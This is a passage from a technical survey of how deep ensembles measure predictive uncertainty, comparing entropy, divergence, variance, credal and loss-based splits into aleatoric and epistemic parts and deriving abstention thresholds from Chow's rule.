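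The pairwise divergence is 0.004 bits at A, 0.014 at B, 3.248 at C and 0.934 at D. The order is the same as for mutual information, but the totals at C and D are now 3.33 and 1.47 bits, which exceed the maximum entropy of 1 bit for two classes.

The new total rises under every nontrivial mean-preserving spread, so it resolves Wimmer and colleagues' objection that total entropy doesn't change with the spread. However, it worsens the problem with ignorance and conflict. The pairwise divergence is 0.721 bits for the coin that could have any bias (ignorance), but infinite for the coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed (conflict), because each candidate assigns probability 0 to an outcome to which the other assigns probability 1.

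Even without zeros, the pairwise divergence depends heavily on how extreme the members' probabilities are. If the members at C moved from 0.01 and 0.99 to 0.001 and 0.999, mutual information would rise from 0.919 to 0.989 bits, but the pairwise divergence would rise from 3.25 to 4.97 bits. The pairwise divergence is therefore sensitive to the overconfidence that temperature scaling is meant to correct.

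Schweighofer and colleagues tested how well the measures separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from two difficult sets: ImageNet-O, which tests unfamiliar inputs, and ImageNet-A, which contains natural images that mislead classifiers. Across four ways of producing ensemble members, the pairwise divergence had a higher AUROC than mutual information in seven of eight comparisons. The largest gain, from 0.694 to 0.813, was on ImageNet-A with an ensemble whose members differed only in the network's last layer. But total entropy reached 0.819 there, so the gain mostly reflects how poorly mutual information performed.

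The later paper *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) places both measures in a family of nine. Each measure compares a predicting model with a stand-in for the true model. The predicting model and the stand-in can each be one fixed model, the averaged prediction or a random draw from the candidates. The result is guaranteed to be finite only when the stand-in is the averaged prediction.

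In this family, the aleatoric part is the entropy of whichever model makes the prediction. If a random member predicts at C and another random member is treated as the truth, the total of 3.33 bits splits into 0.08 aleatoric and 3.25 epistemic. If the averaged prediction replaces the first member's, the total is the same, but it splits into 1 and 2.33. In their tests, the best measure depended on the task and on how they sampled the members.

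### Variance gates

Gillis and colleagues offer their variance-gated ensembles as a cheaper alternative to comparing all pairs, since a hundred members have 9,900 ordered pairs. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, however, nobody needs to go through the pairs. The new total equals

−Σₖ p̄ₖ × (average of log₂ pₖ over the members),

and subtracting the average member entropy leaves the pairwise divergence. The work then grows in proportion to the number of members, as it does for mutual information.

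Their score for deciding whether to trust a prediction uses only the two classes with the highest averaged probabilities, p̄₁ and p̄₂, and the standard deviations s₁ and s₂ of the members' probabilities for them:

r = (p̄₁ − p̄₂) / (s₁ + s₂),  score = 1 − (1 − e⁻ʳ) p̄₁.

The score is low if the leading class is probable and its lead is large compared with the disagreement. It is 0.47 at A and 0.64 at D, whereas total entropy is higher at A than at D. The score's ordering is sensible if the prediction serves only to pick a class, since all members choose the same class at A. But the score is 1 at both B and C, because r is 0 whenever the top two classes tie, regardless of how much the members disagree. The score therefore can't separate the two inputs that motivated the split.

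Gillis and colleagues also build a gate into training. It multiplies each member's probability for class k by 1 − exp(−p̄ₖ/(cₖsₖ)), where the network learns the constant cₖ, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At B and C, equal constants give both classes the same factor, so rescaling restores the original probabilities. At D, with both constants set to 1, the gate favours class 1 and lowers mutual information from 0.319 to 0.247 bits. In their tests, the gate raised the accuracy of a five-network ensemble on CIFAR-10 from 83.6% to 87.5%. Its effects on calibration were smaller and less consistent elsewhere.

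On CIFAR-10, the decision score ranked images in nearly the same order as mutual information, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for deep ensembles. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlation was 0.77, partly because the score doesn't count disagreement about unlikely classes. With a hundred members and a thousand classes, computing the score took 0.5 microseconds per input, compared with 2.9 for mutual information. Both times are tiny compared with the time needed to run a hundred networks.

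Gillis and colleagues also measured how strongly each score concentrates on a few images, and interpret this as concentration on difficult ones. But the calculation uses only the scores, without checking which predictions were wrong. Squaring a score would increase its concentration without changing the order of the images. Their tests on unfamiliar inputs are better evidence. In those tests, the proposed score was about as good as mutual information with some ensembles and slightly better with others. They recommend it as a complement, not a replacement.

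### Starting from the loss

Shannon entropy is tied to log loss, and other losses give different splits. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) argue that the choice of loss determines the uncertainty measure, so we don't need axioms to choose one. The loss has to be proper, meaning that no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher expected loss.

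For a proper loss, let U(p) be the expected loss when the labels follow p and we predict p. We can then split U(p̄) in the same way as total entropy:

1. Draw a member at random and a label from its prediction. The label follows p̄, so predicting p̄ has an expected loss of U(p̄).
2. If the drawn member is m, predicting p̄ has an expected loss of U(p⁽ᵐ⁾) plus the regret of predicting p̄ when p⁽ᵐ⁾ is right.
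3. Averaging over the members gives U(p̄) = average U(p⁽ᵐ⁾) + average regret.

With log loss, the average regret is the mutual information. The Brier score sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the class that occurs and 0 for the others. With this score, U(p) is the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ), and the average regret is the sum of the variances vₖ. At D, the total of 0.403 splits into 0.257 and 0.146.

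Variance avoids the objection about shifts because it doesn't change when all the members move together. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), a paper on variance-based measures, notes that the entropy-based approach violates the axiom requiring this. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) computes the variance separately for each class, which shows which classes the uncertainty comes from. However, variance gives a weak signal for rare classes. Toure and Stephens point out that it can't exceed p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ), so a class with an averaged probability of 0.01 has a variance below 0.01 even if the members disagree as much as possible.

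*Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* compared variance-based and entropy-based measures on 99 mostly small data sets, using classifiers that judge whether an input has the same class as each training example. The variance-based measures matched or outperformed the entropy-based ones.

Changing the loss doesn't remove the objection about ignorance. U is concave for every proper loss, so a mean-preserving spread can't lower the average regret. A coin known to be either two-headed or two-tailed will therefore never have a lower average regret than a coin that could have any bias.

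Bickford Smith and colleagues went further in a 2025 version of their argument. As Alamri and colleagues summarise it, uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that a decision-maker can achieve under the model's own beliefs. If the decision is to name a class and a wrong answer has a loss of 1, the uncertainty is 1 minus the highest averaged probability. Knowing which member is right would lower the expected loss by 0 at A, 0.05 at B, 0.49 at C and 0.05 at D. The reduction is the same at B and D, although D has 44 times as much mutual information. At D, the members differ greatly in confidence, but this has little effect on the best choice of class.

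This approach makes the purpose explicit, and someone for whom some errors are worse than others can build that into the loss. But no single measure then suits every use of the same ensemble, and the result still describes the model's beliefs, which may be wrong. Alamri and colleagues therefore add a term for the distance between the averaged prediction p̄ and the true probabilities p. With log loss, this term is D(p̄‖p). At C, it is 0 if the true probability of class 1 is 0.5 and 2.33 bits if that probability is 0.99, while total entropy, average member entropy and mutual information are the same in both cases. This term captures something the other measures leave out, but we can't compute it without knowing p.

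### Distances and sets of predictions

The distance-based approach measures how far the second-order distribution is from one with no uncertainty of a given kind. A distribution has no epistemic uncertainty if all its weight is on one prediction. With two classes, we can use as the distance the average amount by which the members' probabilities would have to move. At D, moving the four members to a single shared prediction takes an average move of 0.27, which is the epistemic part. Moving each member to its nearest certain prediction takes 0.23, and moving all of them to the same certain prediction takes 0.28.

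The parts add up to 0.50 but the total is 0.28, so this kind of measure isn't additive. The objection about shifts doesn't apply to it, because moving all members together doesn't change the distances between them. However, the numbers depend on the chosen distance, and we can no longer interpret the epistemic part as information gained from a label.

Another proposal uses a credal set, which is a set of candidate predictions without weights for how probable each one is. For two classes, we can form one from an ensemble by taking every probability between its members' lowest and highest predictions. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe two ways to split the set's uncertainty, both using the highest entropy in the set as the total. One takes the lowest entropy as the aleatoric part and the difference as the epistemic part. The other takes a generalised Hartley measure as the epistemic part and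 the rest as the aleatoric part.

The Hartley measure of a set of possible classes is the logarithm of its size. To generalise it to a credal set, we find the smallest probability that any prediction in the set gives to each group of classes. We subtract whatever the smaller groups inside it already account for, multiply the remainder by the logarithm of the group's size, and add up the results. With two classes, the total in bits equals the width of the probability interval. With many classes the measure becomes impractical, because the number of groups doubles with every added class.

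The table compares the epistemic parts for the four inputs and the two workshops' coins. Its rows have different scales, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Coin with any bias | Two-headed or two-tailed coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.919 | 0.319 | 0.279 | 1 |
| Pairwise divergence | 0.004 | 0.014 | 3.248 | 0.934 | 0.721 | infinite |
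| Variance (Brier score) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.480 | 0.146 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| Gain in naming the class | 0 | 0.050 | 0.490 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| Average move | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.490 | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| Highest minus lowest entropy | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.919 | 0.919 | 1 | 1 |
| Generalised Hartley measure | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.980 | 0.540 | 1 | 1 |

Only the two credal measures give the coin that could have any bias the highest possible score, as Wimmer and colleagues want. They do so because they depend only on the range of the candidates, which is 0 to 1 for both coins. In an ensemble, a single outlying member can therefore raise the score sharply. If 99 members predict 0.5 and one predicts 0.99, mutual information is 0.009 bits, but the highest entropy minus the lowest is 0.919 bits, the same as at C. Adding members can widen the set but never narrow it, so a larger ensemble will tend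 to get a higher epistemic uncertainty score than a small one.

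## Whether disagreement among trained networks tracks missing knowledge

All the measures of epistemic uncertainty compared so far are computed from the members' predictions. The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seed, so they are a sample of the networks that training tends to produce, not draws from a posterior. If two very different networks fit the data equally well but training always ends at the first, adding more seeds will not produce the second.

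Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that disagreement among trained networks reflects the training procedure, not epistemic uncertainty. The argument starts with a fault in the definition of epistemic uncertainty that would remain even if we had the exact posterior.

### A hidden bit that more data can't reveal

Suppose inputs come from two regions, and all the training data come from region 0. A fair coin toss sets a hidden bit. In region 0, every label is a fair coin flip, whatever the hidden bit is. In region 1, every label equals the hidden bit. We have to predict a label in region 1.

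1. The labels in region 0 have the same distribution for both values of the hidden bit, so even a million of them provide no information about it. The probability of class 1 in region 1 stays at one half, and total entropy stays at log 2 nats, or 1 bit.
2. Someone who knew the hidden bit would know the label, so the entropy that remains given the bit is 0.
3. The mutual information between the label and the hidden bit is the difference, log 2 nats, however much of the same data arrives.
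4. A single label from region 1 reveals the hidden bit, and mutual information drops to 0.

Mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, counts this whole bit as epistemic. But epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more training data would remove, and more data from region 0 removes none of it. By that definition the bit is aleatoric, yet the measured aleatoric part is 0. Young concludes that "epistemic" can't mean both the mutual information and whatever more training data removes. Bickford Smith and colleagues' definition, which uses the prediction a model would make after unlimited training, would also make the whole bit irreducible if the unlimited data all came from region 0.

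Young proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more examples from the same source would remove and a part that only examples from elsewhere would remove. This distinction is useful for deciding whether to respond to a high score by collecting more of the same data or different data.

The contradiction is exact only if no training data fall in region 1. In a noisy version of the example, labels in region 1 match the hidden bit 90% of the time, and the mutual information starts at 0.368 nats (0.531 bits). Ten labels from region 1 lower it to at most 0.006 nats on average. If any fixed share of the training data comes from region 1, however small, the mutual information eventually approaches 0 and the two meanings agree, but this may take a very long time. If one example in a million falls in region 1, at least a quarter of the mutual information remains after 780,000 examples.

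One defence is that some data could, in principle, reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but replies that people act on a narrower meaning, in which more of the same kind of data would reduce it. An active learning system may respond to high epistemic uncertainty by requesting more examples from the usual source, and researchers often validate a measure by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows.

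Young also claims that more data of the familiar kind can raise epistemic uncertainty, but this is less convincing. The example has two candidate models of a curve. They agree on the interval that contains the training data, but one allows larger swings outside it. As the number of training points grows from 2 to 32, the mutual information between a new observation outside the interval and the choice of candidate rises from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. However, the curve is still unknown under each candidate, and the calculation treats that uncertainty as aleatoric. If we count it as epistemic, new data change mutual information by exactly as much as total entropy, which they can't raise on average.

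The result still leads to a statistical test. If the mutual information about the choice of candidate falls significantly as familiar data accumulate, those data help to identify the right candidate. In simulations, the test detected such help in all ten runs where it was present and in none of the ten where it was absent. But the test needs the exact mutual information, which we can compute only when we know the prior, and Young argues that an ensemble's estimate cannot replace the exact value.

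### Training can remove the disagreement

In the noisy version of the example, a faithful sample from the posterior would have half its members predict 0.1 in region 1 and the other half 0.9. It would look like input C, and its mutual information would be 0.368 nats. Young's collapse theorem gives conditions under which trained networks look like B instead. It concerns networks that train on many tasks and receive each task's data as part of their input. It assumes that:

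- the networks can represent the best possible prediction given a task's data, and no other prediction has an equally low average loss;
- with enough training, networks from almost all seeds come arbitrarily close to that prediction;
- the measure of disagreement is bounded, changes continuously with the predictions, and is zero when the members agree.

All members then approach the same prediction, so their disagreement goes to zero regardless of the true mutual information. In region 1 the shared prediction is 0.5, because the hidden bit is 1 in half of the tasks.

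Young tested whether disagreement tracks missing knowledge using ensembles of eight small networks. Each training example was a new task with its own hidden bit, and the network had to predict a label in region 1 from twelve random bits unrelated to the label. After 10 training steps, the ensembles' mutual information averaged 0.231 nats. After 30,000 steps it averaged 0.00035, about a thousandth of the true value of 0.368. The early figure was no better as an estimate, because it came from the networks' random starting weights.

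The networks' prediction of 0.5 is the best available here, and the total entropy of 1 bit is correct. The only error is in the split, which assigns the whole bit to average member entropy. A calibration check would not reveal this error, because events with a predicted probability of 0.5 do happen half of the time.

An ordinary deep ensemble doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. It trains on one fixed data set, which in this example has no labels from region 1. Young's networks learned to predict 0.5 there because they were trained on labels from region 1, each from a task with a new hidden bit. With a single data set, the training loss doesn't determine the prediction in region 1, so the members have no unique best prediction to converge to. The theorem is more relevant to models that learn new tasks from examples in their input.

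### Starting weights can create disagreement

Young's inflation theorem is closer to the ordinary case. It covers linear regression with noiseless labels and more weights than training examples. Each ensemble member starts from random weights with standard deviation α and follows gradient descent until it fits every example exactly.

1. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that affect the predictions on the training examples.
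2. In all other directions, the weights keep their random starting values.
3. For a new input x, let u be the length of the part of x that lies in those other directions. The variance of the members' predictions at x is then α²u².

If the true weights come from a prior with standard deviation τ in every direction, the exact posterior variance at x is τ²u², so the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². Doubling the starting weights quadruples the disagreement, even though the data and the fit stay the same. Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 members, at eleven starting scales from 0.03 to 10. The formula's median error was 1.9%, and the ensemble's variance matched the posterior variance only where α equaled τ.

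Young takes this as evidence that disagreement tracks the training procedure instead of the epistemic uncertainty, but the theorem shows only that disagreement has the wrong scale. Both variances contain the factor u², which is zero for combinations of the training inputs and grows as an input departs from them, so the ensemble ranks all inputs correctly whatever the value of α. The wrong scale is harmless if we refer the most uncertain tenth of inputs to a human, but not if we use a fixed threshold. The correct ranking depends on a prior that treats all directions alike, and real networks are not linear. Young places practical ensembles somewhere between the two theorems but does not measure where.

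### Fisher information and the bootstrap

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* comes to a more favourable view of the same ensembles. Jain and Bates start from the mutual information under the exact posterior and prove that, for a large number n of training examples, it is approximately

(1/2n) (s₁/p₁ + … + s_K/p_K) nats,

where pₖ is the true probability of class k at the input and sₖ/n is the variance of the fitted model's probability for that class. The value of sₖ comes from the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish between neighbouring parameter values. This is the earlier approximation of mutual information by variances, with the variances now derived from the model and the amount of data.

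For a coin, s₁ and s₂ both equal p₁p₂, so the bracket equals 1 and mutual information is about 1/(2n) nats, whatever the coin's bias. After 100 tosses, that is 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits. The exact calculation for the workshop coin, which landed heads 90 times, gives the same result.

We can also estimate the variance of a fitted model with the bootstrap, which refits the model to many randomly reweighted copies of the data. Jain and Bates prove that the mutual information among the refitted models approaches the Bayesian value as n grows. In the experiments described earlier, they split this mutual information into a seed part and a data part, and the seed part was larger on every task. They also compared the seed part with the mutual information of an ordinary deep ensemble trained on the full data. The ensemble's value was 0.83 to 0.94 times as large, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96.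 In their view, deep ensembles work because they capture the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from random training, which is apparently most of it.

The experiments are good evidence about the source of the disagreement, but the theorem doesn't show that the size of the disagreement is right. The theorem covers models fitted by maximum likelihood. It assumes that the true probabilities are among the candidates and that enough data would single out one parameter setting, which fails in Young's two-region example. Under these assumptions, each copy of a large data set has essentially one best fit whatever the seed, so the seed part would be close to zero. The theorem therefore justifies the data part, but most of the disagreement among real networks is the seed part. The analysis doesn't rule out that the starting weights determine the scale of the seed part, as they do in Young's linear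 model.

Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. Averaging more networks makes the prediction depend less on the seeds, but it can't provide information about a region without training data.

### Disagreement shrinks in larger networks

Averaging can also make disagreement disappear without adding knowledge. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10, divided them into groups and treated each group's averaged prediction as one member. The mutual information between groups shrank as the groups got larger, even on photographs of house numbers, which are unlike anything in CIFAR-10. It must shrink because the average of a large group is close to the average of all possible networks, whichever networks are in the group. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network averages over its internal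 units in a similar way, so an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles.

To test for such an effect, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and made their inner layers up to 128 times wider. Accuracy rose only from 98.0% to 98.5%, but mutual information fell to a quarter on test digits and by about half on pictures of clothing. The wider networks had seen no more clothing than the narrow ones, so the drop is hard to explain by better knowledge.

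Kirsch also searched a single wide network for ten sub-networks that each classify digits well. These sub-networks had one and a half times as much mutual information on digits as an ensemble of ten separately trained wide networks, and three quarters as much on clothing. This fits the hypothesis, but the search rewarded sub-networks for being different, so it may have created some of their disagreement. Kirsch doesn't claim that the result proves the mechanism.

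Christensen and colleagues offer a second explanation. They trained image networks with 4 to 41 million parameters and found that as the networks grew, both parts of total entropy fell and mutual information's share of the total dropped to about 20%. Larger networks are more confident, and the limit on small ensembles described earlier then makes most of the entropy count as aleatoric. They regard this as only one cause of the drop.

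The architecture matters as well as the size. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules and road maps by repeatedly combining the representation of each point with those of its neighbours. Networks trained with different seeds made nearly the same predictions. In classification, an ensemble of five gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability than a single network, compared with about 20% more in older work on images. Using ten members or testing on shifted data made little difference.

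Vieira and colleagues found that the ensemble's log loss on a map of traffic speeds was 2.39, worse than the 1.37 of a constant prediction that ignores the road. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere, including far from the measured roads. They attribute the lack of disagreement to the smoothing over neighbours, which limits how much the networks can differ.

These results suggest that disagreement becomes less useful as networks grow. The latest test, on language models, is more encouraging. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measure disagreement by how much the log loss falls when they pool the members' predictions of the next token. (They pool by averaging log probabilities, but mutual information followed similar trends.) A member's avoidable loss is then the sum of two parts:

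avoidable loss of the average member = disagreement + avoidable loss of the pooled prediction.

The last term includes all errors that the members share, which no comparison between them can reveal. In the model families studied, both terms fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters. In a model ten times as large, disagreement was 17% to 37% lower, depending on the family, while the other term was 32% to 53% lower. Disagreement therefore made up a growing share of what the models still had to learn. On this account, some of the fall in disagreement is what we should expect from models that have learned more.

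That conclusion depends on how much of the loss is unavoidable, which nobody knows for natural text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had to estimate it, and for some values within their range, the share of disagreement grows only slowly. For individual passages, they also used divergence from a fixed reference model, typically a larger one, as a proxy for missing knowledge. Among the larger public models, disagreement predicted this divergence better than a single model's entropy did. This is the most direct evidence in favour of ensembles, although the divergence misses errors that the reference model also makes.

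The amount of disagreement still depends heavily on how engineers build the ensemble. Members that shared the first half of their training and then continued with different data orders disagreed about 63% less than separately trained models. Low-rank adapters, which need less compute because they train only small additions to a shared model, reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. Penalizing members during training for being too similar raised disagreement, but it also made the individual members worse, which largely cancelled the benefit. A threshold chosen for one kind of ensemble will therefore be wrong for another, even if both have learned from the same text.

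### Two estimates that rank images alike

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh found that mutual information and average member entropy ranked images in nearly the same order, although the rankings should often differ if the first measures missing knowledge and the second measures ambiguity. They tested twelve methods that produce several predictions per image, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. All methods used the same pretrained network design and trained for 50 passes over ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve.

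Even perfect estimates would be somewhat correlated, since ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues put this inevitable correlation at no more than 0.45 and attribute the rest to the formulas that split total entropy. But the formulas alone don't make the two estimates correlate positively. For inputs A to D the rank correlation is −0.8, because C has the highest mutual information and the lowest average member entropy. A more likely explanation is that trained networks seldom produce predictions like those for C. As images get harder, the networks become less confident and also disagree more with each other.

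Later work has softened the result, though *Position* (2025) still treats it as a reason to give up on an exact split. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that deep ensembles trained from scratch separate the two parts better than other methods. On ImageNet, their mutual information behaved as an epistemic measure should, but their average member entropy also responded to epistemic uncertainty. Training from scratch may matter because members that start from the same pretrained weights have less room to disagree, as did the language models with shared training.

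The main weakness of such benchmarks is that nobody knows the true uncertainties. A follow-up co-authored by Mucsányi, *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by taking the inputs from 13 real data sets and generating the outputs from random functions with known noise. This made it possible to compute the exact posterior and compare 17 methods with it. The true aleatoric uncertainty and the true posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42. A standard deep ensemble's estimates of the two had a correlation of 0.36, so they were no more entangled than the true values.

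The follow-up covers only regression on tables of numbers, so it doesn't overturn the ImageNet result. It also shows that low correlation between the estimates doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. The methods' epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.69 with the expected excess error of their own predictions. All of them tracked the spread of the plausible functions better than they tracked this error, which also includes the method's bias.

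### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often test epistemic measures on inputs unlike the training data, where networks clearly lack knowledge. But *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that calculating mutual information doesn't involve comparing an input with the training inputs. Disagreement can detect an unfamiliar input only if the members happen to respond to it differently, which engineers have to check for each application.

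The evidence so far is mixed. In Kirsch's experiment with images of digits and clothing, the AUROC of mutual information rose from 0.824 to 0.848 as the networks became wider, even though their disagreement shrank. This is possible because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, not on their size. Total entropy did slightly better at every width, rising from 0.833 to 0.851. But when each ensemble member was a group of CIFAR-10 networks, detection became worse as disagreement shrank. Kirsch also cites earlier work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

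Christensen and colleagues left three classes out of training and used them as the unfamiliar inputs. Average member entropy, which is supposed to measure ambiguity, often detected these inputs better than mutual information did. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, similarly reports that aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and that epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as aleatoric ones.

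One reason may be that an unfamiliar image often shares features with several known classes. A network trained only on cats and dogs may give a fox a probability near one half for each, and other networks trained on the same data may do the same. The result looks like B, and the split counts the members' shared uncertainty as aleatoric.

Mucsányi and colleagues used corrupted ImageNet photographs as unfamiliar inputs, and again the score that worked best for a given method was often not based on disagreement. The best detector overall compared a network's internal representation of an image with those of the training images. They had tuned it on corruptions of the same strength as in the test, and its advantage vanished at the next strength.

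Wizgall and colleagues show how much the result depends on the kind of unfamiliarity. They trained their methods on white wines and tested whether the epistemic estimates were higher for red wines than for other white wines. In a second test, they kept only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data. The table gives some of the AUROC values. VLGP, a Gaussian process method, was one of the two methods whose estimates came closest to the true uncertainty in the main benchmark.

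| Score | All wines | Wines at similar distances |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained on both kinds of wine | 0.997 | 0.954 |

When all wines are included, the red ones lie so far from the white ones that a simple distance can tell them apart, so nearly any reasonable method does well. Among wines at similar distances, the red ones differ from the white ones only in how their properties combine. The deep ensemble did best of the 17 methods in this harder comparison because its members disagreed more about red wines, but it still scored far below the 0.954 that a trained classifier reached. VLGP was barely better than guessing, although its estimates for white wines were much more accurate than the ensemble's.

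Success at detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore poor evidence that an epistemic estimate is correct. A correct estimate may also fail at detection, because an unfamiliar input can be easy to predict if the usual rules still apply to it. Familiar inputs can be hard to predict if they lie where the training data are sparse. When choosing a score for rejecting unfamiliar inputs, it helps to compare several on the kind of shift expected and on data of realistic size. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, methods ranked substantially differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for nine of thirteen tasks.

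## Which quantity to threshold when an ensemble may abstain

An ensemble can abstain by computing a score for each input and declining to predict when the score is above a threshold. The right score depends on how bad each kind of error is and on what happens to the inputs the ensemble declines. Once we know both, we can derive the score with a short calculation, and it is often not an entropy.

### Chow's rule

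Suppose that naming the wrong class has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, whatever the input. For example, if an error costs a company 500 dollars and a human check costs 100, c is 0.2.

1. If the class probabilities at an input are p₁, …, p_K, naming class k is wrong with probability 1 − pₖ. This is also its expected cost.
2. The best class to name is the most probable one, which has an expected cost of 1 − max p.
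3. Abstaining costs c, so it is better to abstain when 1 − max p is greater than c.

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states it for any number of classes. The true probabilities are unknown, so an ensemble has to use its averaged prediction instead. If the members are draws from a posterior, this is still the best rule, because the averaged prediction is then the probability of each label given the prior and the training data. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that the rule performs poorly if the probabilities are badly wrong.

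The estimated error, 1 − max p̄, is 0.425 at A, 0.5 at B and C, and 0.28 at D. With c = 0.3 the ensemble should predict only at D, and with c = 0.45 it should also predict at A. The rule treats B and C the same for every c because it depends only on the members' average, not on how much they disagree.

With two classes, the top probability is at least one half, so the ensemble never abstains if c is 0.5 or more. Charoenphakdee and colleagues assume that c is below 0.5 for any number of classes, which means abstaining whenever the best guess is more likely wrong than right. They also point out that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities. If c is 0.2, top probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Their method therefore trains one yes-or-no classifier per class, with a penalty of 1 − c for a false yes and c for a false no. The best classifier for each class outputs yes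 only if that class has a probability above 1 − c, and the system abstains when all of them output no.

It can be hard to say how bad abstaining is compared with making an error, especially if errors harm patients while abstaining takes up a doctor's time. We could instead fix the coverage and minimize the average loss on the inputs the classifier keeps, or limit that loss and maximize the coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Průša and Voráček, 2021) proves that both problems, like Chow's, are solved by keeping the inputs whose expected loss is below some threshold. If many inputs lie exactly on the threshold, the classifier may have to keep a random share of them.

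For example, suppose A, B, C and D occur equally often and their estimated errors are correct. At a coverage of one half, the ensemble should keep A and D, which gives an average error of 0.353. If the requirement is instead that the average error be at most 0.36, the ensemble can also keep about 5% of the inputs like B and C, chosen at random. It can keep A, whose error is above the limit, because D's lower error keeps the average within it.

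For all three problems, a score only has to rank the inputs by expected loss. Franc and colleagues call such a score proper. Vote entropy is not proper even with two classes, because it is 0 at A and 1 at D although an error is more likely at A.

### Total entropy with two classes and with more

With two classes, total entropy is a proper score. It depends only on the top probability, and it falls steadily as that probability rises from one half to 1. Chow's rule is therefore the same as abstaining when total entropy exceeds

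h(c) = −c log₂ c − (1 − c) log₂(1 − c).

For c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.722 bits. The threshold is far from proportional to c, so it is easy to choose one that gives errors a strange weight relative to abstentions. A threshold of 0.5 bits, half the maximum, corresponds to c = 0.11 and makes an error count nine times as much as an abstention. At 0.9 bits, an error counts only about three times as much.

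The equivalence also requires both kinds of error to have the same cost. Suppose missing a disease costs 1, a false alarm costs 0.1 and a referral costs 0.05. If the probability of disease is p, the expected cost is p for answering "healthy" and 0.1 × (1 − p) for answering "ill". Referral has the lowest expected cost when p is between 0.05 and 0.5. A patient with a probability of 0.1 should therefore get a referral and one with a probability of 0.9 shouldn't, but the entropy is 0.469 bits for both. We need separate thresholds for answering "healthy" and "ill". *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes how to choose them from the ROC curve, which plots the share of real cases detected against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged as ill. The two thresholds correspond to the points on the curve that minimize the total cost.

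With three classes, total entropy is no longer proper, even if all errors cost the same. Compare two averaged predictions:

- (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an entropy of 1 bit and an estimated error of 0.5.
- (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has an entropy of 1.37 bits and an estimated error of 0.4.

If c is 0.45, the ensemble should abstain on the first input and predict on the second. No entropy threshold achieves this, because any threshold low enough to make the ensemble abstain on the first input also makes it abstain on the second.

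The mismatch can be much larger with many classes. Suppose an averaged prediction gives one of a thousand classes a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999. Its entropy is 1.47 bits, higher than the 1 bit for an even choice between two classes, but its estimated probability of error is only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the even choice. An ensemble that abstains on the inputs with the highest total entropy first will therefore reject an input it would probably classify correctly before one it has only an even chance of getting right.

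### How far entropy and error can diverge

Entropy still limits the estimated error, and the error limits the entropy. Let e be the estimated error. We can draw the label in two stages, as in Shannon's third requirement. The first stage decides whether the label is the top class, which has an entropy of h(e). With probability e, a second stage picks one of the other K − 1 classes, and this adds at most log₂(K − 1) bits. Therefore

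h(e) ≤ H(p̄) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1).

The upper limit is Fano's inequality, which *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) gives in this form for averages over many inputs. The thesis *Quantum information theory* proves it in much the same two stages, using an extra variable that records whether the guess was wrong. Entropy reaches the upper limit when the remaining probability is spread evenly, as in the example with a thousand classes, and the lower limit when all the remaining probability is on one class.

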